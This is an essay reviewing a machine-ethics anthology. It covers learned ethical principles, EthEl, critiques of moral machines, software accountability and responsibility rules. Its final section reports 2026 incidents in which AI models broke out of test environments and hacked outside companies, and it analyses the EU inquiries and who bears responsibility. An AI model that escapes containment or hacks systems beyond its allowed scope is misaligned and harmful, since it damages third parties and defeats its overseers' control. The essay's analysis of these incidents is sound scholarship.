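| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The program subtracts the scores for accepting the refusal from those for trying again and checks the differences against a principle it has learned. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree, or severely violate the duty to do good. In this case, the health worker should try again. If the patient were clear-headed and refused because of a long-held religious belief, the decision would be fully autonomous and the health worker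 should accept it, however dangerous the infection.

To learn the principle, the program started with the rule that any action is preferable to any other, which fits every right answer and every wrong one. The Andersons gave it four cases with the correct answers, and made four wrong answers by swapping the two actions in each case. The program narrowed the rule until it covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases on the Andersons' scale, and the learned principle gave the correct answer in the other 14. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they credit the idea to John Rawls, who proposed that philosophers generalise from their intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases and repeat.

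The program's score of 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds, because the Andersons drew the correct answers from one published discussion and assumed that experts in medical ethics would agree with them. It is interesting that a short rule fits those judgements, but the result does not show whether they were right. A person also had to answer questions about how autonomous the refusal was and how much harm would follow, which is usually the hard part at a bedside. The system's great merit is that its principle fits in one sentence, so a doctor who disagrees can say exactly what is wrong with it.

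The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. As the hours pass, the score for doing nothing gets worse, until EthEl reminds the patient. If the patient keeps refusing and the danger becomes serious enough, it alerts the doctor.

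### Critics and replies

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that machine ethicists have given no good reason for their project. They first deny that machines used in serious situations must make moral decisions. For example, Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still decides what to do.

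Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think machine ethicists confuse morality with safety. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors to keep people safe, but nobody proposes making these machines moral agents. If engineers can't predict what a complex machine will do, they can restrict where people use it. Nobody worries that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, is unpredictable, because it can only play Go. It also isn't always clear what an ethical machine should do. If an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, either fetching it or refusing could be the wrong choice. They conclude that governments should put a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

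In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers reply to the critics separately, alone or in pairs. They agree on little except that the research is worthwhile. Adam Poulsen rejects the claim that moral machines are inevitable but wants them in care work, where patients' values differ, and not in surgery. Alan Winfield is sceptical about using them at all but values them as a scientific experiment. The Andersons say they too want humans to decide where the ethics is in dispute, and that a machine's designers and builders should be blamed for its bad behaviour.

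Fabio Fossa gives the best answer to the Corti example. He argues that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who hands the whole task to a machine also hands over the judgement. Corti's makers avoided this by automating only part of the task. Ben Byford adds that a person can't always stay in charge, since a car may have to react before its passenger has looked up.

An engineer could replace EthEl's principle with a timer that calls the doctor two hours after a missed dose. That would be simpler and perhaps safer, but whoever chose two hours would have weighed the patient's freedom against the patient's health. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can fairly say that a person should do this weighing in advance, and the Andersons can fairly answer that two hours is too long for one drug and too short for another. The two sides are not far apart on a medicine reminder. Formosa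 and Ryan sensibly propose asking which kind of moral machine belongs in which setting, instead of arguing about moral machines in general.

The advice to restrict the setting works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because people consult it about almost anything. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document of written values, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Training on reasons shapes the model's behaviour but doesn't produce a one-sentence principle that a doctor could read and dispute, like the one the Andersons derived from verdicts. The company also tells the model to rank human oversight above its own ethical judgement for now, because training may have given it flawed values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably ask why anyone should sell such a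 system before that doubt is settled.

### What the companion volume adds

The series splits this debate unevenly between this anthology and a companion volume. In the companion volume, Wallach and Asaro placed Floridi and Sanders's paper directly before "Un-making Artificial Moral Agents", which Johnson wrote in 2008 with Miller, one of this anthology's editors. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Johnson and Miller want responsibility to remain "tethered to humans".

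This anthology presents levels of abstraction mainly through writers who doubt Floridi and Sanders's use of them. Johnson gives the idea a paragraph, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use it in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) to show differences between people and computers. Neither paper is a fair substitute for the original, and without Floridi and Sanders's matchbox example it is hard to see why anyone found their view attractive.

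On machine ethics, though, Wallach and Asaro's collection has the wider range. This book includes Allen and colleagues and the Andersons, who all support machine ethics. Wallach and Asaro add Drew McDermott's "Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI", along with attempts to program Kant's ethics and to prove by formal logic that a robot will do only what its rules permit. They also include Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on whether an artificial intelligence could be a legal person.

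The companion volume also gives more room to machines far more capable than people. It includes Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, and its appendices reprint the Future of Life Institute's open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial" and the accompanying list of research priorities. In this anthology, Allen and colleagues dismiss as science fiction the idea that advanced robots will enslave or exterminate humanity. The Andersons treat such fears as a reason for machine ethics, which they think may be a more realistic remedy than the technologist Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies.

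## Who answers for what a machine does

Johnson and her opponents agree that nobody should blame a computer, so any blame for a harmful program must fall on a person. It is often hard to tell which person. Part V includes two 1994 papers on this problem. Helen Nissenbaum asks why so often nobody answers for software that has done harm. W. R. Collins, Keith Miller, Bethany Spielman and Philip Wherry ask how good a program must be before release.

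### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum uses "accountability" to mean answerability. An accountable person has to explain what happened and accept blame where it is due. Floridi and Sanders use the word in a weaker sense, to mean being the source of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* contrasts Nissenbaum's accountability with liability, which is mainly about who must legally pay for the harm. An insurer, for example, can compensate a victim without anyone finding out what went wrong.

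Nissenbaum thinks four things obstruct accountability, one of which she calls the problem of many hands. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all influenced how the machine worked and how it was used, but each person's part seemed too small, or too far from the patient, for that person to be blamed.

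Another barrier is treating bugs as inevitable. If a payroll program pays everyone twice in a leap year, its maker may say that all software has bugs. That is true, but it doesn't excuse a bug that an ordinary test might have caught. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake. The excuse is plausible because the computer was part of the cause, and accepting it ends the conversation before anyone asks who entered the data or approved the program.

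The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their programs but use the licence to disclaim responsibility for any damage. This had changed little by 2012, when Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* noted that most developers, commercial and open-source alike, disclaimed all warranties even when people used the software as intended.

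Nissenbaum wants the profession to set a clear standard of care, so that people can tell a negligent programmer from an unlucky one. She also proposes strict liability for consumer software and for software with a large effect on society, so that producers would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Strict liability would give companies a reason to find their own bugs. But it fits badly with volunteers who give their code away, and because it only secures payment, the explanation Nissenbaum cares about might still never come.

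### When software is good enough

Collins and his co-authors point out that testing can't show that a large program is free of errors. Even a program that matches a perfect specification can do harm if someone uses it wrongly. AT&T, the American telephone company, had strong reasons to get its software right, yet a software fault crippled its long-distance network in January 1990. Since perfection isn't possible, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk seldom make that decision.

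Their method adapts John Rawls's idea of a fair agreement. They distinguish four parties: the provider who makes the software, the buyer, the user, and the penumbra, their term for everyone else the software affects. In a hospital, the buyer might be an administrator and the user a nurse, while the patients are in the penumbra. The four negotiate rules for releasing software without knowing which party they will turn out to be. A negotiator who might turn out to be the patient won't accept a rule that lets the provider save money at the patient's expense.

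Collins and colleagues think the negotiators would agree on three rules. Nobody should increase the harm to the least advantaged party. Nobody should risk adding harm to an already dangerous situation. When the provider has to weigh money against harm, it should make only trade-offs it could defend in public.

Suppose a company writes a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses. It catches more errors than the pharmacist does, but it sometimes misses errors in doses for newborns. Its overall record supports releasing it. But under the first rule, the hospital shouldn't rely on it for newborns, who would be worse off than before and can't protect themselves. The second rule calls for extra caution in intensive care. If the company wants to skip a month of testing to beat a competitor, it should imagine explaining that decision to the newborns' parents.

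This gives a comparative answer to Miller's old question of how good is good enough. A program should leave the most vulnerable people no worse off than they would be without it. The method doesn't produce a number, and reasonable negotiators might disagree about how much danger to accept for a large benefit. It also requires the provider to have some idea of what the program will do, which is harder if the program changes after release.

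### Programs that rewrite themselves

Frances Grodzinsky, Miller and Marty Wolf take up that case in their 2008 paper in Part II and ask whether a program could change so much that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They use two levels of abstraction, the user's view and the designer's view, and imagine that a table controls the program by giving the next step for every situation the program can be in.

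If the trading program that works while its owner sleeps has an unmodifiable table, an entry such as "if the price falls by 5%, sell" stays the same for as long as the program runs. The owner sees the program buy one day and sell the next and may think it is learning, but the designer can see that the table never changes. At the designer's level, the program isn't adaptable, so it fails one of Floridi and Sanders's own conditions for agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

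If the table is modifiable, the program can change some of the table's entries. It might move the selling point between 2% and 10% as it gains experience, and settle on 7%. The designer chose the range but not the final figure.

A program with a fully modifiable table can replace any entry, including the ones that control how it makes replacements, so in time nothing the designer wrote may remain. Grodzinsky and colleagues allow that such a program might have "learning*" and "intentionality*", where the asterisks mark a machine's version of a human capacity, and that it might meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Even so, they say, the designer retains strong moral responsibility, having written the first table and decided to let the program rewrite it.

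Having originated the program isn't enough to support this last step about the designer. Parents also start something that goes on to rewrite itself, and few people think they answer for everything their adult children do. But parents don't specify a child's character in detail, test it and sell thousands of copies, and adult children, unlike the trading program, can answer for their own crimes. The better reason to hold the designer responsible is the one Johnson used for her worm, that the designer risked other people's safety by releasing something unpredictable. Responsibility should then vary with the risk, so a designer who runs the program on a sealed computer has less to answer for than one who connects it to a stock exchange.

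The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because it is unfair to blame people for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. If the risk is what matters, the gap is narrower than he suggests, because the designer knew the program was unpredictable, even without being able to predict the particular trade. If the program were also responsible in its own right, that would do little to excuse the designer, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't lessen the guilt of the man who hired him.

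Today's language models don't fit neatly into the three cases. A company usually stops changing a model's internal numbers when training ends, so in use the model resembles a program with an unmodifiable table. But nobody wrote those numbers, and nobody can read them the way the trading program's designer could read its table. Whether anyone understands the table seems to matter more for responsibility than whether it can change.

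### The five rules

Part II ends with "Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts", a short document also called The Rules. According to Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein's *The rules* (2011), it grew out of a March 2010 workshop on pervasive and autonomous technology, attended by about 40 people at the Poynter Center, an American ethics institute. The workshop's director, Ken Pimple, suggested drawing up principles for such technology, but Miller thought the group needed principles for all computing artifacts first. A computing artifact is anything people make that includes an executing computer program, so a pacemaker and a spreadsheet both count.

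Miller wrote a draft, which he jokingly called the manifesto, and sent it to Johnson and two others. By May the group included Nissenbaum, Moor, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, and by the end of July Miller had sent version 22 to 77 people. The first version had two principles. Version 27 has five rules, here in paraphrase:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for the effects they could foresee. They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses it.
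2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people join in. Each person answers for what the artifact does after its release, as far as that person could reasonably have foreseen it.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for how they use it.
4. To act responsibly, all these people must make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around the artifact, meaning the people, customs, laws and equipment that it works with.
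5. People who make, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the system around it.

Rule 2 directly addresses the problem of many hands. If ten engineers approve a faulty brake, each is responsible for the faults he or she could have foreseen, and that responsibility is not reduced because nine others also approved it.

Grodzinsky and colleagues show why the word "knowingly" matters in Rule 3. In 2010 several financial companies cut their ties with WikiLeaks, a website that had published secret American documents. Supporters of the site then installed software that let others use their computers to flood the companies' websites with messages. Criminals had long installed similar software on computers without the owners' knowledge. The attack is the same in both cases, but only owners who knowingly installed the software are responsible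 for it as users.

The Therac-25 shows why the committee wanted rule 4. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* points out that the operator can't see a patient in trouble if someone unplugs the treatment room camera, and that unreported accidents help cause later ones. An engineer who checked only the machine would miss both problems. For rule 5, Grodzinsky and colleagues recall an Intel processor that made errors in certain divisions. Intel first played down the fault, then replaced the chips for free under pressure from engineers.

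Unlike a professional code, The Rules belong to no profession or organisation, as Taddeo and Miller note. They also differ in that users can sign them as well as engineers, and in being meant to be easy to revise. Gotterbarn wanted computing ethics to concentrate on what professionals control, while Miller's committee also included the customer. But nobody can expel a person who breaks The Rules, the way a professional body can expel a member who breaks its code. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about The Rules' authority. Signatures show agreement but give people who haven't signed no new reason to comply.

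The document hasn't evolved as quickly as its authors hoped. It went through 22 versions in five months and reached version 27 by May 2011, but Grodzinsky and colleagues were still quoting that version in an article published in December 2012. The number of signatories also grew little. Miller's column *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2011) put the number of contributors at 50, and the later article has "over 50" signatories. Still, Moor, Johnson, Allen and Wallach, who disagree about much else in this field, were able to work together on one page about responsibility.

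Much of the agreement depends on the word "foreseeable", which the rules don't define. Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret it broadly. They suggest that the developers of quantum computers are morally responsible for the effects on society if those machines break today's encryption. That danger is foreseeable, but so are many effects of almost any powerful tool. A rule that holds a physicist responsible for a future bank robbery needs a limit that it doesn't yet have.

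### Harm without an author

In a 2013 essay, Luciano Floridi describes a different difficulty, which he calls distributed morality. Many agents interact, each doing something neutral or negligible, and the combined result is good or evil. He compares this to distributed knowledge. If one detective knows that the thief had a key and another knows that only the caretaker had one, together they know who did it, although neither does alone.

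Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street to save each of them a minute. No driver does anything wrong, but within a month the street is too dangerous for children to cross. Under rule 3, each driver is responsible only for one harmless trip, so no driver is to blame for the danger. Floridi therefore looks at what he calls infraethics, the arrangements that make good or bad results more likely without being good or bad in themselves. Limiting through traffic might make the street safer, whoever is to blame.

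Miller's committee has a partial answer. The app's designers can see all the trips at once, so they can foresee what no driver can, and under rule 4 they should look. The answer fails when nobody can see the whole system. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs that many firms had designed separately reacted to one another. Nobody had designed the market these programs formed together. Even if all the firms should have foreseen the danger of a crash, that would not settle who caused this one.

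An ordinary car lies between these cases. In Part II, Karl Koscher and ten colleagues show that an attacker with access to a car's internal network could interfere with systems that affect safety, including the brakes. Carmakers buy many of a car's computers from other companies. The supplier of the brake controller may reasonably assume that only trusted parts will send it commands, and the supplier of the radio may never think about brakes. Each part could meet its specification and the car could still be unsafe.

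This resembles distributed morality, except that a car, unlike the stock market, comes from a company that chose the parts and sold the result. Under rules 1 and 4, the carmaker has the most to answer for because only it can test the whole car. Under rule 2, the suppliers can't use the carmaker's responsibility as an excuse if they could have foreseen that someone would connect a radio to the brakes. So many parties can contribute to a harm that one of them could have prevented. Floridi's account is most useful when no one was in a position to prevent the harm, and the rules offer little help in those cases.

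### The European inquiries of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other developers' models. Days later Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission was in talks with both firms by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

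In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen announced that the office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. But the Commission's spokesperson said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies, as Stanciuc recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests, as Constantin noted in *‘AI must remain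 under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The five rules have no research exemption. Rule 1 applies to people who design or develop an artifact, whether or not they have released it, so the companies' staff are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their tests. In Anthropic's case the models were taking cybersecurity tests, and it is easy to foresee that a model given hacking tasks might hack a real system if it reached the internet. Whether the staff could have foreseen that it would reach the internet depends on how they built the test environment and what earlier tests had shown. After these disclosures, any laboratory that runs such a test will find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen this outcome.

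Under Rule 4, the testers had to consider the network connection and the outside companies. Under Rule 2, the team that trained the model can't pass all the responsibility to the team that built the test environment, and neither team can excuse itself by pointing to weak security at the companies the models hacked. The rules also don't allow anyone to blame the agents. Headlines about "rogue" agents that "escaped" come close to Nissenbaum's scapegoat, because they blame the software and leave out whoever gave it the task and the connection.

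The rules don't settle how much effort would have been reasonable. A stricter test environment takes more time and may make the test less realistic, and a laboratory could argue that it has to find out what its models can do before customers do. Collins and colleagues would ask whether the laboratory could defend that trade-off to the companies whose systems the models entered. Those companies were in the penumbra of the experiment, affected by it without having agreed to take part.

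Rule 5 is also hard to apply. Both companies disclosed what had happened, and documents that a regulator finds insufficient aren't necessarily deceptive. The rule forbids deceiving users, but it doesn't require a company to tell a regulator, or the victims, everything it knows. No rule covers what the companies owe the organisations they harmed, or which individuals inside a company of thousands should answer for the harm. The Commission can fine the company, but finding out who decided that the test environment was safe enough would take an investigation inside the firm.
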